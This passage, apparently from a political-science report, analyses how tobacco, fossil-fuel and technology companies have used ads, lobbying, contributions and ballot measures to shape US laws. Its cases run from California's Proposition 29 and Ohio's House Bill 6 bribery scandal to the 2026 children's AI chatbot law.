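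Proposition 29 offers the best evidence that advertising changed a result. It had a large lead in polls earlier in 2012, before the industry ran ads across much of the state, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Tobacco industry's ad blitz helps sink ballot measure* (2012). Shortly before the vote, only half of likely voters supported it. A week after the election, the margin was 29,949 votes, according to *With 398,000 votes left to count, Philip Morris and Reynolds' lead* (Glantz, 2012). That count would have reversed if about 15,000 people had switched sides.

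The ads could have decided a contest this close, but so could other factors. In a UCSF (2012) blog post, Glantz himself gave most of the credit for the defeat to a Los Angeles Times editorial that made one of the industry's arguments about where the money should go. Support for ballot measures also tends to fall as voters learn about their drawbacks, which can happen without a large ad campaign.

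Money probably helped health groups oppose the industry, but they didn't need to match its spending. During the Proposition 188 campaign, two health foundations paid for ads naming the largest donor on each side, Philip Morris and the American Cancer Society. The Los Angeles Times' *Ad War Escalates in Battle Over Proposition 188* reports that the ads had a budget of up to $4 million and that support for the measure fell sharply after they began. The industry, which had campaigned quietly by mail, responded with heavy television advertising. Telling voters who was behind the measure seems to have affected support more than the industry's much larger budget did, although polls alone can't separate the effect of the foundations' ads from that of other news.

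The health side's stronger funding in 2016 and 2022 fits this account, but other things changed too. Proposition 29 was on a June primary ballot, while Proposition 56 went to a larger electorate in a presidential election. Fewer Californians smoked by then. The size of the tax does not explain the different results, because voters approved a $2 increase four years after rejecting a $1 increase.

Including other states makes it clearer that the results depended on what voters were deciding. From 1988 to 2006, the industry lost 32 of 42 statewide tobacco measures. It won six of the 20 that dealt only with tobacco taxes, but voters rejected all four measures that it sponsored, each of which would have set weak smoking rules. In 2006, voters in Arizona, Nevada and Ohio faced an industry measure and a stricter one from health groups on the same ballot, and all three states passed the stricter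 measure and rejected the industry's.

Opponents have more arguments against a tobacco tax than against a smoking ban, because they can attack the tax's cost and how the government will spend the proceeds. Those objections may persuade even people who dislike smoking. Money seems to have helped the industry most when a tax was already vulnerable. Even then, the industry didn't always need to outspend the tax's supporters. Missouri voters narrowly rejected a tobacco tax in 2006 although health groups had spent $6.7 million and the industry $5.3 million.

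### Congress in 1998 and 2009

The tobacco industry's largest federal advertising campaign targeted a bill rather than an election. In June 1997 the major tobacco companies agreed with state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation in return for protection from many lawsuits. The deal needed approval from Congress, where Senator John McCain's version would have cost the companies about $516 billion, raised the price of a pack by $1.10, and given them less legal protection. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on ads that presented the bill as a tax on working people.

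In June, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three short of the 60 needed, and it died. The industry spent far more on advertising than on direct gifts. In *Tobacco PAC Campaign Contributions Total More Than $1 Million*, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids counted $1.2 million in tobacco PAC contributions to members of Congress, including 33 senators, from January 1997 through June 1998. That count left out gifts from tobacco executives and the unlimited donations to parties that were legal at the time.

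The ads may have turned voters against the bill, or they may have given senators who already disliked it a popular reason to vote no. The bill's growing cost and a series of controversial amendments also made it harder to pass. The Senate's rules helped the industry in any case, because it needed only 41 of 100 senators to withhold their votes, while winning a ballot measure would have taken half the voters. The companies still faced legal problems after the bill was blocked, and in November 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

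Congress later reconsidered federal regulation without the large price increase. A 2004 bill would have given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported it, but most of its competitors did not. Senate negotiators approved the FDA provision, but most House negotiators rejected it. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the negotiators who voted no had received, on average, nearly five times as much tobacco PAC money as those who voted yes. This comparison has the same weakness as the simpler studies of contributions, and it covers very few people.

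A similar bill passed the Senate 79 to 17 and became law in June 2009 as the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Philip Morris again supported it, while its rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. The companies' interests differed because advertising limits make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader, and reviews of new products favor those already on sale. Philip Morris could also expect to gain from predictable rules and a better reputation.

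Philip Morris's support affected what was in the law. The act banned most flavored cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavor. In May 2008 an African American tobacco prevention group left the coalition supporting the bill, calling the exemption an unacceptable concession to Philip Morris, according to Tobacco Analysis (2008), a blog critical of the bill. The act let the FDA restrict menthol later but barred it from banning cigarettes altogether.

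The split made the law easier to pass because the industry was no longer united against it. But Philip Morris had also supported FDA authority in 2004, when the provision failed. It mattered more that Democrats had since won both houses of Congress and the presidency. The earlier defeats also had not deterred lawmakers for long, since many senators kept supporting FDA authority after the 1998 campaign.

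### Overriding, defunding and delaying laws

When the industry could not prevent smoking rules, it tried to have them set at a level of government where it had more influence. By 1994 California had about 300 local laws on smoking. Fighting every city council separately was difficult, and a small group of volunteers could win a local campaign, but one preemptive state law could cancel the existing rules and prevent new ones. AB 996 and Proposition 188 both followed this strategy. They paired modest statewide limits with a ban on stricter local ones, so the campaign for Proposition 188 could advertise it as "tough but fair".

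Health groups sometimes accepted preemption in exchange for a strong state law. California's AB 13, enacted in 1994, made most workplaces smoke-free but ended local control over smoking in the workplaces it covered. Its supporters argued that cities would no longer need that power. Aguinaga and colleagues found that places such as Gilroy went on to ban smoking in workplaces the law had exempted, while Santa Monica's new council dropped a recently passed local ordinance in favor of the state standard. A state law that raises the standard in most places can therefore still weaken protections in cities that had stricter rules.

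Preemption was also easier to win in a state capitol than in a public campaign. *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals and gifts* lists state preemption of local tobacco ordinances among the laws the industry seeks, and quotes a 1992 Philip Morris document: "we will never be liked and what we want is to be ignored". But these victories can be reversed, as they were when several states restored local control over smoking in the 2000s.

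Lawmakers could also leave a law in place and take away its money. Proposition 99 reserved 20 percent of its revenue for anti-smoking education and 5 percent for research. In 1994 California's legislature cut these shares to 13.3 and 0.8 percent and moved the difference to medical care. The California Medical Association led the public lobbying for this change, which makes it hard to tell how large a part the tobacco industry played. The industry's trade association said it didn't care how the state spent the money, but Philip Morris reported lobbying on the bill. Health groups sued, and a judge ruled the diversion illegal within months.

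The industry found another way to delay a law in 2020, when California banned the sale of most flavored tobacco products, including menthol cigarettes. The 2009 federal act had left states free to restrict sales. California's ban was due to take effect in January 2021, but the state constitution lets opponents of a new law force a public vote on it, called a veto referendum. They have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, then about 623,000. If they succeed, the law is suspended until the vote.

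Tobacco companies funded a successful petition to put the ban to a vote at the next statewide general election, in November 2022. Voters upheld the ban by approving Proposition 31, 63 percent to 37, and it took effect in December. The petition still gave the companies almost two more years of sales. Such a petition can pay for itself even if the companies lose the vote, as long as the profits from the delay exceed the cost of collecting signatures.

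## Fossil fuels: rewarding allies, blocking bills and reversing laws

Oil, gas and coal companies and electric utilities have spent decades trying to stop or undo climate laws. They have used campaign contributions, lobbying and ballot measures, and in Ohio one utility paid bribes. Like tobacco contributions, oil and gas contributions in Congress went mostly to members who already agreed with the industry. There is better evidence that groups with ties to the industry made Republicans afraid to support climate policy, but several other changes were pushing the party in the same direction.

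### Contributions that follow votes

Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, asked whether the industry's money comes before lawmakers' votes or after them. They matched oil and gas contributions to members of Congress from 1990 to 2018 with the members' scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that grades them from 0 to 100 on how often they vote for environmental policies. For each of the 14 pairs of consecutive elections, they tested whether a member's score predicted contributions in the next cycle, controlling for current contributions, and whether contributions predicted the next score, controlling for the current score.

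Votes against environmental policies predicted more industry money in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a member who cast 10 percent more of these votes received an extra $1,700 in the following cycle. The figure was highest in 2016, at $5,400.

Contributions predicted later votes in only two of the 14 pairs. In the stronger of these, each $10,000 that a member received in 2004 was associated with voting against environmental policies an additional 1 percent of the time in 2006. The average across all pairs was about a tenth of that. At the average rate, the industry would have to give a member roughly $500,000 to shift 5 percent of the member's votes.

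Goldberg and colleagues conclude that companies reward members for votes they have already cast. But if members can predict the reward, it is also an incentive, and expecting it may have influenced their votes. The incentive looks weak for most members. The average estimate implies that a member who always voted against environmental policies would receive only $8,500 more in the next cycle than one who did so half the time, if both had received the same amount before.

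The statistical model included only past votes and past contributions. Representing an oil-producing state could therefore explain some of the link, since it would attract industry money and also give a member reason to vote the industry's way. The study covers only members who stayed in office, so it can't detect the effect of money that helped elect new ones. It also leaves out independent expenditures and spending that a group only threatened.

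### Lobbying over the Waxman-Markey bill

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) found a larger effect when they studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill. But they measured lobbying, so their result isn't direct evidence about election spending.

The bill would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, a system called cap and trade. It passed the House by seven votes in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, roughly 14 percent of all lobbying spending in those two years, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

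Lobbying records show who spent money but not always which side they were on, so Meng and Rode inferred this from market prices. At the time, people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of its chances. The researchers checked whether each company's shares rose or fell as those chances improved. In an invented example, if the bill's chances rise by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fall by 0.3 percent more than the wider market can explain, investors seem to expect the bill's passage to cost the company about 3 percent of its value. The researchers told Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, that this method let them avoid relying on companies' own statements, which may be unreliable.

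Meng and Rode then compared each company's expected gain or loss with its lobbying spending. They estimated the effect on the bill with a model in which companies lobby out of self-interest and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Companies that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate Undermined by Lobbying* reports that all the lobbying together lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent. Meng and Rode multiplied that 13-point drop by $467 billion, an estimate of the worldwide climate damage the bill would have prevented, to get an expected cost of about $60 billion.

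By this estimate, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing even without lobbying. The figures rest on the strong assumptions that bettors judged the bill's chances reasonably well and that no other news consistently moved the shares and the bets together. The study covers only publicly traded companies, although McMahon, in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, notes that these accounted for about 86 percent of lobbying spending on the bill. It also can't fully separate the effect of lobbying from that of other events, such as the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which left Democrats without the 60th vote they needed to overcome a filibuster.

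Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, applied a similar kind of model to all federal energy legislation in the Congress before Waxman-Markey, but found that lobbying had only a "very small" effect on whether a policy became law. The average return on lobbying was still over 130 percent, because a slight change in the odds can be worth a lot to a company with enough at stake. The two findings are compatible if lobbying matters more on an unusually large and closely contested bill, but Kang's is the safer guide to ordinary bills.

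Companies both inside and outside the fossil fuel industry stood to gain or lose from Waxman-Markey. Among those that stood to lose, FedEx and Boeing spent the most on lobbying. Those that stood to gain included Chevron, General Electric and the California utility PG&E. General Electric and PG&E each spent more than FedEx. Meng and Rode suggest that the losing companies may have been better organized or better informed, but they lacked the data to test this. They also calculated that lawmakers could have improved the bill's chances by giving more free permits to the companies most likely to oppose it.

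### Deterrence through Republican primaries

In 2008 the Republican nominee for president, John McCain, ran an ad that praised him for having "sounded the alarm on global warming". Three years later, reporters struggled to find Republicans in Congress who would acknowledge the issue. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch founded and funded, claimed some of the credit for the change.

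The group's main tool was a pledge to oppose any climate legislation that would bring a net increase in government revenue. By election day in November 2010, 165 members of Congress and candidates had signed it, and so had 83 of the 92 newly elected members, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How the GOP came to view climate change as fake science* (2017). An investigation by American University's Investigative Reporting Workshop, quoted by Grist, found that 76 of the 85 new House Republicans had signed. Of those 76, 57 had received money from Koch Industries' political action committee.

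The pledge, though, is better evidence of what Republican candidates thought was safe to promise than of what changed their minds, because signing required no sacrifice and many of these candidates probably opposed climate taxes already. A signer could also still support a carbon tax if other taxes fell by the same amount. In Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action*, a representative of the group said it objected to "government bureaucrats getting their hands on more money".

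Bob Inglis, a six-term Republican congressman from South Carolina, became the standard example of what could happen to a dissenter. He won the 2008 general election by 23 points but lost a primary runoff in June 2010 by 71 percent to 29, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*. He accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax offset by tax cuts, which the pledge's wording would have allowed.

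Inglis had given his party's voters several other reasons to be angry. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* called his 2008 vote for the bank bailout his "biggest sin", ahead of his climate position, his opposition to sending more troops to Iraq and his vote to reprimand a fellow South Carolina Republican. Inglis himself said that climate had hurt him most, in an interview quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *GOPers Learn the Perils of Being 'Politically Incorrect' on Climate*. He also blamed his refusal to endorse conspiracy theories about President Obama. He lost by such a wide margin that climate alone is unlikely to have decided the race, and none of these explanations involves fossil fuel money.

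A defeat can still deter other lawmakers if they believe that the loser's position on climate caused it. Senator Richard Lugar of Indiana, who had backed a regional cap-and-trade program, lost his 2012 primary after conservative super PACs targeted him. He acknowledged other causes, but said that opponents had used his climate views against him and that Republicans were "very sensitive to that possibility". He added that some of them stayed quiet even though they privately favored action.

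Tim Phillips, the president of Americans for Prosperity, described deterrence as a goal. He told The New York Times (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News) that the fate of Republicans who had promoted green energy showed the rest "that we would spend some serious money against them". In a PBS interview, Breslow's *Tim Phillips* (2012), he agreed that Republicans who supported green energy did so at their political peril, and said that his group had worked hard to make it so. An advocacy group has an obvious reason to exaggerate its power, but Phillips also described limits to what money can do by itself. He said that a group with only television ads was "dead", and credited his group's activists with putting pressure on lawmakers in their own districts.

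Representative Fred Upton of Michigan did change his position when the threat model would predict. He had called climate change a serious problem, but soon after the 2010 election he removed references to it from his website and said he did not accept that people were causing it. He was then competing to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee against a Texan who mocked climate science. Upton may have feared a primary challenge, but he had a more immediate need for his Republican colleagues' support to become chair.

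The timing suggests that much of the Republican shift had other causes. In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) found that doubt about global warming rose sharply among Republican voters from 2006 to 2007 or 2008. Fox News broadcast 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007, and from February 2007 its coverage increasingly presented climate science as a hoax. McCain stopped sponsoring bills that environmental groups supported during his 2007–08 campaign. All of this happened before the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began in 2009 and before *Citizens United* in January 2010.

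That makes it hard to accept the claim from the office of Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator who campaigns on climate, that "this single court decision" deprived the country of a decade of climate legislation. Only eight House Republicans had voted for Waxman-Markey in June 2009, seven months before the ruling. Republican leaders had also decided to oppose Obama's whole agenda, and several represented coal states where the bill threatened jobs. After 2012, Obama used existing law to limit power plant emissions without Congress, which Phillips said hardened Republican opposition.

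Skocpol still considers primaries important. In 2010, Tea Party voters and wealthy conservative donors together defeated several established Republicans, including Representative Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade. Skocpol argues that these defeats intimidated the remaining moderates. Money and the threat of it probably mattered most at this stage, by deterring a few possible supporters of climate legislation after most of the party had already come to oppose it. In 2017, the few House Republicans still taking modest steps on climate came mostly from swing districts, where they had more to fear from the general election than from a primary. This is consistent with primaries deterring other Republicans, although voters in swing districts may simply have wanted more action on climate.

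A few wealthy fossil fuel company owners with strong political views were apparently willing to spend on this campaign, but the industry as a whole did not direct it. Phillips said in the PBS interview that most big oil companies and utilities had accepted cap and trade, and that large public companies rarely gave to his group because they found it too risky.

### Washington's votes on carbon

In November 2018, voters in Washington State voted on Initiative 1631, which would have charged large polluters a fee on their carbon emissions. Opponents raised $31 million, mostly from oil companies led by BP America and Phillips 66, and supporters raised about $15 million, according to the Associated Press (2018). An early October poll found 50 percent of voters in favor and 14 percent undecided, as reported in Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018). Opponents then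 increased their advertising, and the measure lost with 43.4 percent of the vote.

The late drop in support looks like an effect of the ads, as did the drop before California's tobacco tax lost in 2012. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied this initiative and a different carbon tax that Washington voters rejected in 2016. They estimated that the two campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points. That figure covers everything that happened during the campaigns, including news coverage and both sides' arguments, so not all of it can be attributed to the oil companies. The 2016 measure won only about 41 percent of the vote, even though its opponents spent far less.

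Anderson and colleagues also found that ideology, measured by votes on other initiatives, explained 90 percent of the difference in support between precincts. Advertising could still have had a large effect, because ads that lowered support by 10 points in every precinct would not have changed the differences between precincts.

Washington's legislature passed a cap-and-trade law in 2021. Opponents put a repeal on the ballot in 2024, and 62 percent of voters rejected it, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington I 2117, Prohibit Carbon Tax Credit Trading Initiative (2024)*. This time the climate side had more money. It spent $16 million defending the law, including about $8.7 million on television ads, while the main group behind the repeal spent $850,000 on television, according to The Columbian's *WA natural gas measure still close*.

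The better-funded side won in both 2018 and 2024, but each time it was also the side campaigning for a no vote. Voters who are unsure about a measure often prefer to leave things as they are. That preference helped the oil companies in 2018 and, after the legislature had passed the law, helped the law's defenders in 2024.

### How utilities reversed state laws

Washington's law survived a single public vote, but utilities and their allies have often weakened state laws through repeated efforts in legislatures. The political scientist Leah Stokes traces several of these conflicts in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). Many states had adopted clean energy standards, which require utilities to get a rising share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. Stokes argues that when a standard passed, opponents often failed to foresee how much it would cost them, which she calls the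 "fog of enactment". Once they understood the cost, they tried to weaken the law by lobbying legislators and regulators and by working through political parties, the courts and public opinion. A law was safer if it had already built up an industry strong enough to defend it, as Texas's early support for wind power had.

Ohio's law had less protection. In 2008 the legislature passed a clean energy standard and energy-saving requirements almost unanimously. Utilities soon began trying to loosen these rules, and in 2014 lawmakers froze them for two years. Governor John Kasich, a Republican, vetoed a bill to extend the relief in 2016. But opponents needed to succeed only once, and in July 2019 they did, with House Bill 6. The law lowered the renewable energy target from 12.5 percent by 2027 to 8.5 percent by 2026 and ended the energy-saving requirements. It also gave more than $1 billion in customer-funded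 subsidies to two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy, and supported two old coal plants.

FirstEnergy and a subsidiary secretly paid about $60 million to a nonprofit that did not have to name its donors. Larry Householder, a Republican state representative, controlled the nonprofit. In 2018 he used some of the money to help elect allies to the Ohio House, and they then helped make him speaker. He pushed House Bill 6 through the chamber. The nonprofit also paid for a campaign against a petition to put the law to a public vote, and the petition failed.

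Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. FirstEnergy admitted its part in the bribery in 2021 and agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. In March 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Matt Borges, a former chair of the state Republican Party, of racketeering conspiracy. A judge sentenced Householder to 20 years in prison and Borges to five.

Election spending clearly affected legislation in Ohio, but the case is poor evidence about lawful independent spending because Householder both controlled the money and delivered the law in return. The case shows that disclosure rules can miss an explicit bargain, so a lack of documented bargains elsewhere is only modestly reassuring. It also shows that a reversal can last. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021 and the coal subsidies in 2025 but did not restore the original clean energy standard or the energy-saving requirements.

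### The 2025 cuts to federal energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered about a decade of tax credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles and factories that make clean energy equipment. No Republican in Congress voted for it. Supporters hoped new factories and jobs would give Republicans a reason to keep it, and most of the investment companies announced was in Republican districts.

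The plan partly worked at first. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits outright, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. But only two House Republicans voted against President Trump's tax and spending bill in July 2025, so at least 19 of those 21 voted for its large cuts to the credits. The law ended the credits for new electric vehicles in September 2025. It also denied credits to wind and solar projects that started construction after July 4, 2026, unless they were running by the end of 2027.

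Local benefits may still have limited the cuts. A few Republican senators won extra time for wind and solar projects to start construction and helped remove a proposed tax on them. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries lasted longer. Congress also made one carbon capture credit more generous, which helped oil companies that inject carbon dioxide into wells to extract more oil.

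Oil and gas donors had given heavily to Republicans in 2024, but other factors are enough to explain the result. Republicans wanted the savings from cutting the credits to help pay for tax cuts, and Trump had campaigned against the credits. The bill also covered taxes, immigration and health care, so a Republican member who wanted to save a local factory had to vote against most of the party's agenda.

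Trump could also punish members who refused. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had signed a letter in April defending the credits, voted against advancing the bill in June. Trump threatened to back a primary challenger, and Tillis announced the next day that he would not run again. He then voted against final passage, citing Medicaid cuts as his main reason. The three other Republican senators who had signed the letter voted for the bill.

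## Technology companies and ballot measures: Proposition 22 and its counterparts

Tobacco companies had failed to pass their own laws by ballot measure, but ride-hailing and delivery companies succeeded in California in 2020 with Proposition 22. They wrote their own employment rules, spent about $200 million persuading voters to pass them, and left the legislature almost no way to change them. In other disputes, technology companies and their critics spent a small fraction of that amount and got much of what they wanted by threatening to put a measure on the ballot.

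### Proposition 22

The companies wanted to escape Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), a 2019 law that, according to the legal news site JD Supra, expanded a California Supreme Court ruling on who counts as an employee. Under the law's "ABC" test, a company can treat a worker as an independent contractor only if the worker (A) is free from the company's control, (B) does work outside the company's usual business, and (C) runs an independent business doing that kind of work. Uber would have struggled to meet the second condition because its business depends on people driving passengers. Employees are entitled to overtime pay and workers' compensation for injuries, which contractors generally don't get.

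In August 2019, while AB 5 was still before the legislature, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash threatened to fund a ballot measure, pledging $30 million each, and asked lawmakers for a compromise. Lawmakers passed the bill anyway. A year later a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and both companies prepared to suspend service in California until an appeals court put the order on hold.

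The companies spent $200 million supporting Proposition 22 and labor unions spent about $20 million opposing it, which made the contest the most expensive of its kind in the state at the time, according to CBS News' *California app-based drivers to remain as contractors*. The measure kept drivers as contractors but gave them a pay guarantee and, if they worked enough hours, help with health insurance. Ads featured drivers who wanted to choose their own hours, and the companies warned that defeat would mean higher fares, longer waits and less work.

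The companies could also campaign through their own services, a channel the unions could not buy. Uber showed riders its warnings in the app when they tried to book and sent drivers repeated messages in favor of the measure. DoorDash offered restaurants takeout bags printed with the campaign's slogan, and Instacart asked some workers to put campaign stickers in customers' orders. A group of drivers sued Uber, arguing that its messages pressured them to support the measure, but a judge declined to stop the messages before the election.

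Proposition 22 passed with about 58 percent of the vote, or nearly 10 million votes, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2024). Polls by the University of California, Berkeley had put support at 39 percent in September and 46 percent in late October, when 12 percent of voters were undecided. Either nearly all of those voters chose yes or the last poll understated support. Because undecided voters usually vote no, the result is a sign that the campaign worked. But the companies' customers wanted cheap rides anyway, and many drivers did prefer to remain contractors. The 10-to-1 spending advantage probably helped because the message was already easy to accept, since tobacco companies had lost in California with larger advantages.

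### How the companies locked in their rules

California's legislature can't change a law passed by initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it, as Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains. A company whose initiative passes is therefore automatically protected from legislative changes, and it can decide how much of that protection to give up.

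Uber and its allies gave the legislature very little power to amend Proposition 22. An amendment must further the measure's purposes and pass each house with a seven-eighths vote, which is 70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators. Eleven Assembly members or six senators can therefore block any amendment. Even a unanimous legislature could not repeal the contractor rule without voter approval.

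Unions and drivers challenged Proposition 22 in court, arguing that voters could not use an initiative to take drivers out of workers' compensation because the state constitution gives the legislature power to create that system. A trial judge agreed in 2021, but the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the contractor rule in July 2024. It held that the legislature's power over workers' compensation is not exclusive, so voters can legislate on it too, according to JD Supra. The court left a second challenge undecided, as At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024) notes. That challenge would matter if lawmakers tried to extend workers' compensation to drivers without a seven-eighths vote.

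Proposition 22 also classed any law on collective bargaining for drivers as an amendment, which would have required the same seven-eighths vote, but an appeals court struck out that part in 2023. In October 2025, five years after the vote on the measure, the companies' opponents won a real concession when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionize, though they remain contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted the law as part of a deal that also cut the insurance they had to carry.

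### Amazon's losses in Seattle

Amazon had more success threatening a public vote in Seattle than it later had trying to elect the city's council. In May 2018 the council voted 9–0 to tax large companies $275 a year for each employee to pay for housing and homeless services. Amazon and other businesses funded a petition to put the tax on the ballot. The council repealed the tax 7–2 less than a month after passing it, before the public could vote.

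The following year Amazon gave about $1.5 million to the local chamber of commerce's political committee, including $1 million roughly three weeks before the election. The committee backed a candidate in each of the seven council races. Two of them won, including one incumbent.

Amazon's opponents made the donation a major issue, and the presidential candidates Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren condemned it. Kshama Sawant, a socialist council member who had long campaigned against the company, trailed by about eight points on election night but won by about four in the final count. A backlash may explain her win, as many observers said, but ballots counted late in Seattle usually favor candidates on the left, so she might have caught up anyway.

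The effect on policy is easier to see. In January 2020 the council unanimously barred companies with significant foreign ownership from spending on city elections, a rule that covered Amazon. In July it passed a payroll tax on large employers that officials expected to raise more than $200 million a year, over four times as much as the tax it had repealed. The only two members who voted no were the two the chamber's committee had backed. The vote is what one would expect if Amazon's failure had made election spending less of a deterrent, though the pandemic's budget shortfall gave the council another reason to act. By 2023, however, voters had replaced much of the council with more business-friendly members.

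### Privacy law by deadline

Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw an initiative after it qualifies for the ballot, until a deadline in late June. That gives sponsors and lawmakers a last chance to make a deal. Ballotpedia reported that in 2024, sponsors withdrew six of the 12 initiatives that had qualified, several of them after compromises with lawmakers.

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, used this rule in 2018. He spent about $3 million on an initiative that would have let Californians find out what personal data companies held on them and stop its sale. Google, Facebook and three telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to oppose it. After Mactaggart had collected more than 600,000 signatures, lawmakers offered to pass a privacy law if he withdrew the initiative. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on June 28, the last day he could withdraw,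 and the governor signed it that afternoon.

The law gave consumers most of the rights in the initiative but much less power to sue companies that violated them. Companies disliked the law but preferred it to the initiative. Lawmakers could later amend the law by a simple majority, while the initiative would have been much harder to change. The companies also avoided a public campaign about their use of personal data only months after news broke that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users.

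Business groups soon asked lawmakers to narrow the law. Mactaggart responded with Proposition 24, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. The measure passed with 56 percent of the vote in November 2020, on the same day as Proposition 22. A simple majority of lawmakers can amend it, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. Lawmakers can therefore strengthen the rules easily, but a court could strike down an attempt to weaken them. Proposition 24 also guarantees the new agency $10 million a year, which makes it harder to disable the law by cutting off its money, as California lawmakers had tried to do with tobacco education.

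### The children's AI safety initiatives

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, tried a similar approach in 2025. It had sponsored a bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, unless the chatbots met safety requirements. OpenAI and other technology companies lobbied against the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Newsom vetoed it in October. He instead signed a milder bill that required chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to have a plan for responding to users who mentioned suicide.

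Nine days after the veto, Common Sense filed an initiative that went further than the vetoed bill. It would have banned some AI products for minors and let the state seek $25,000 for each violation, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025). Families could have sued for up to $1 million per child, or three times their actual losses if that was more.

OpenAI filed its own initiative in December, largely repeating the law that Newsom had already signed. Under a clause in each initiative, the one with more votes would cancel the other if both passed (Ballotpedia, 2025). OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter measure without persuading anyone to vote against it. Voters who wanted to protect children might have approved both, and the milder one would have needed only slightly more votes.

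The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. The merged measure would have added independent audits, age estimation and parental controls to existing law. But CalMatters (2026) reported that it dropped a proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave families no right to sue over the new duties. Only the attorney general could have enforced them, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful violations.

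Other child safety groups objected. The merged text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026), defined severe harm as significant physical injury, which left out psychological harm. It also required two-thirds of each house to approve any amendment. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy warned that lawmakers would struggle to respond to new dangers. He was also puzzled that Common Sense had made concessions to OpenAI before reaching the legislature, since advocates usually file a very strong initiative and trade parts of it away there.

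The legislature took up the issue anyway. In March, Common Sense endorsed a new bill, SB 1119, whose authors included the sponsors of both 2025 bills. The legislature passed it on August 31, and Newsom signed it on September 10 as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

| Proposal | Main approach | Vote needed in each house to amend | Outcome |
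|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense's initiative (October 2025) | Product bans, audits, lawsuits by families | Simple majority | Too few signatures |
| OpenAI's initiative (December 2025) | Largely repeated existing law | Two-thirds | Replaced by the merged initiative |
| Merged initiative (January 2026) | Audits and parental controls, enforced by the attorney general | Two-thirds | Too few signatures |
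| Adam's Law (September 2026) | Audits, parental controls, company liability | Simple majority | In force from January 2027 |

Adam's Law is stronger than the merged initiative in at least two ways. According to Eichen and Leong (2026, *Adam's Law*), companies must assess the risk of severe psychological harm as well as physical harm. Forlini (2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*) reported that companies can also be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs such as romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. Most of the law's duties start in July 2027. Companies that identify and exclude minors avoid nearly all of them, which helps Anthropic because it does not allow users under 18.

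OpenAI supported the final bill after negotiations that Forlini's sources described as tense. Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak with Newsom about the bill shortly before it passed, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026).

The threat of a ballot measure probably explains OpenAI's first moves better than its later support for Adam's Law. OpenAI went from opposing the 2025 bill to co-sponsoring an initiative within three months of Common Sense's filing. But neither Common Sense's initiative nor the merged one got enough signatures by June 25, the deadline to qualify for the November ballot, so OpenAI no longer faced a vote that year when lawmakers passed Adam's Law. Common Sense could have tried again at a later election, but more likely reasons for OpenAI's support in August are lawsuits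 over suicides, public concern about children and the company's broader decision to help shape state laws.

### When a threat works better than a campaign

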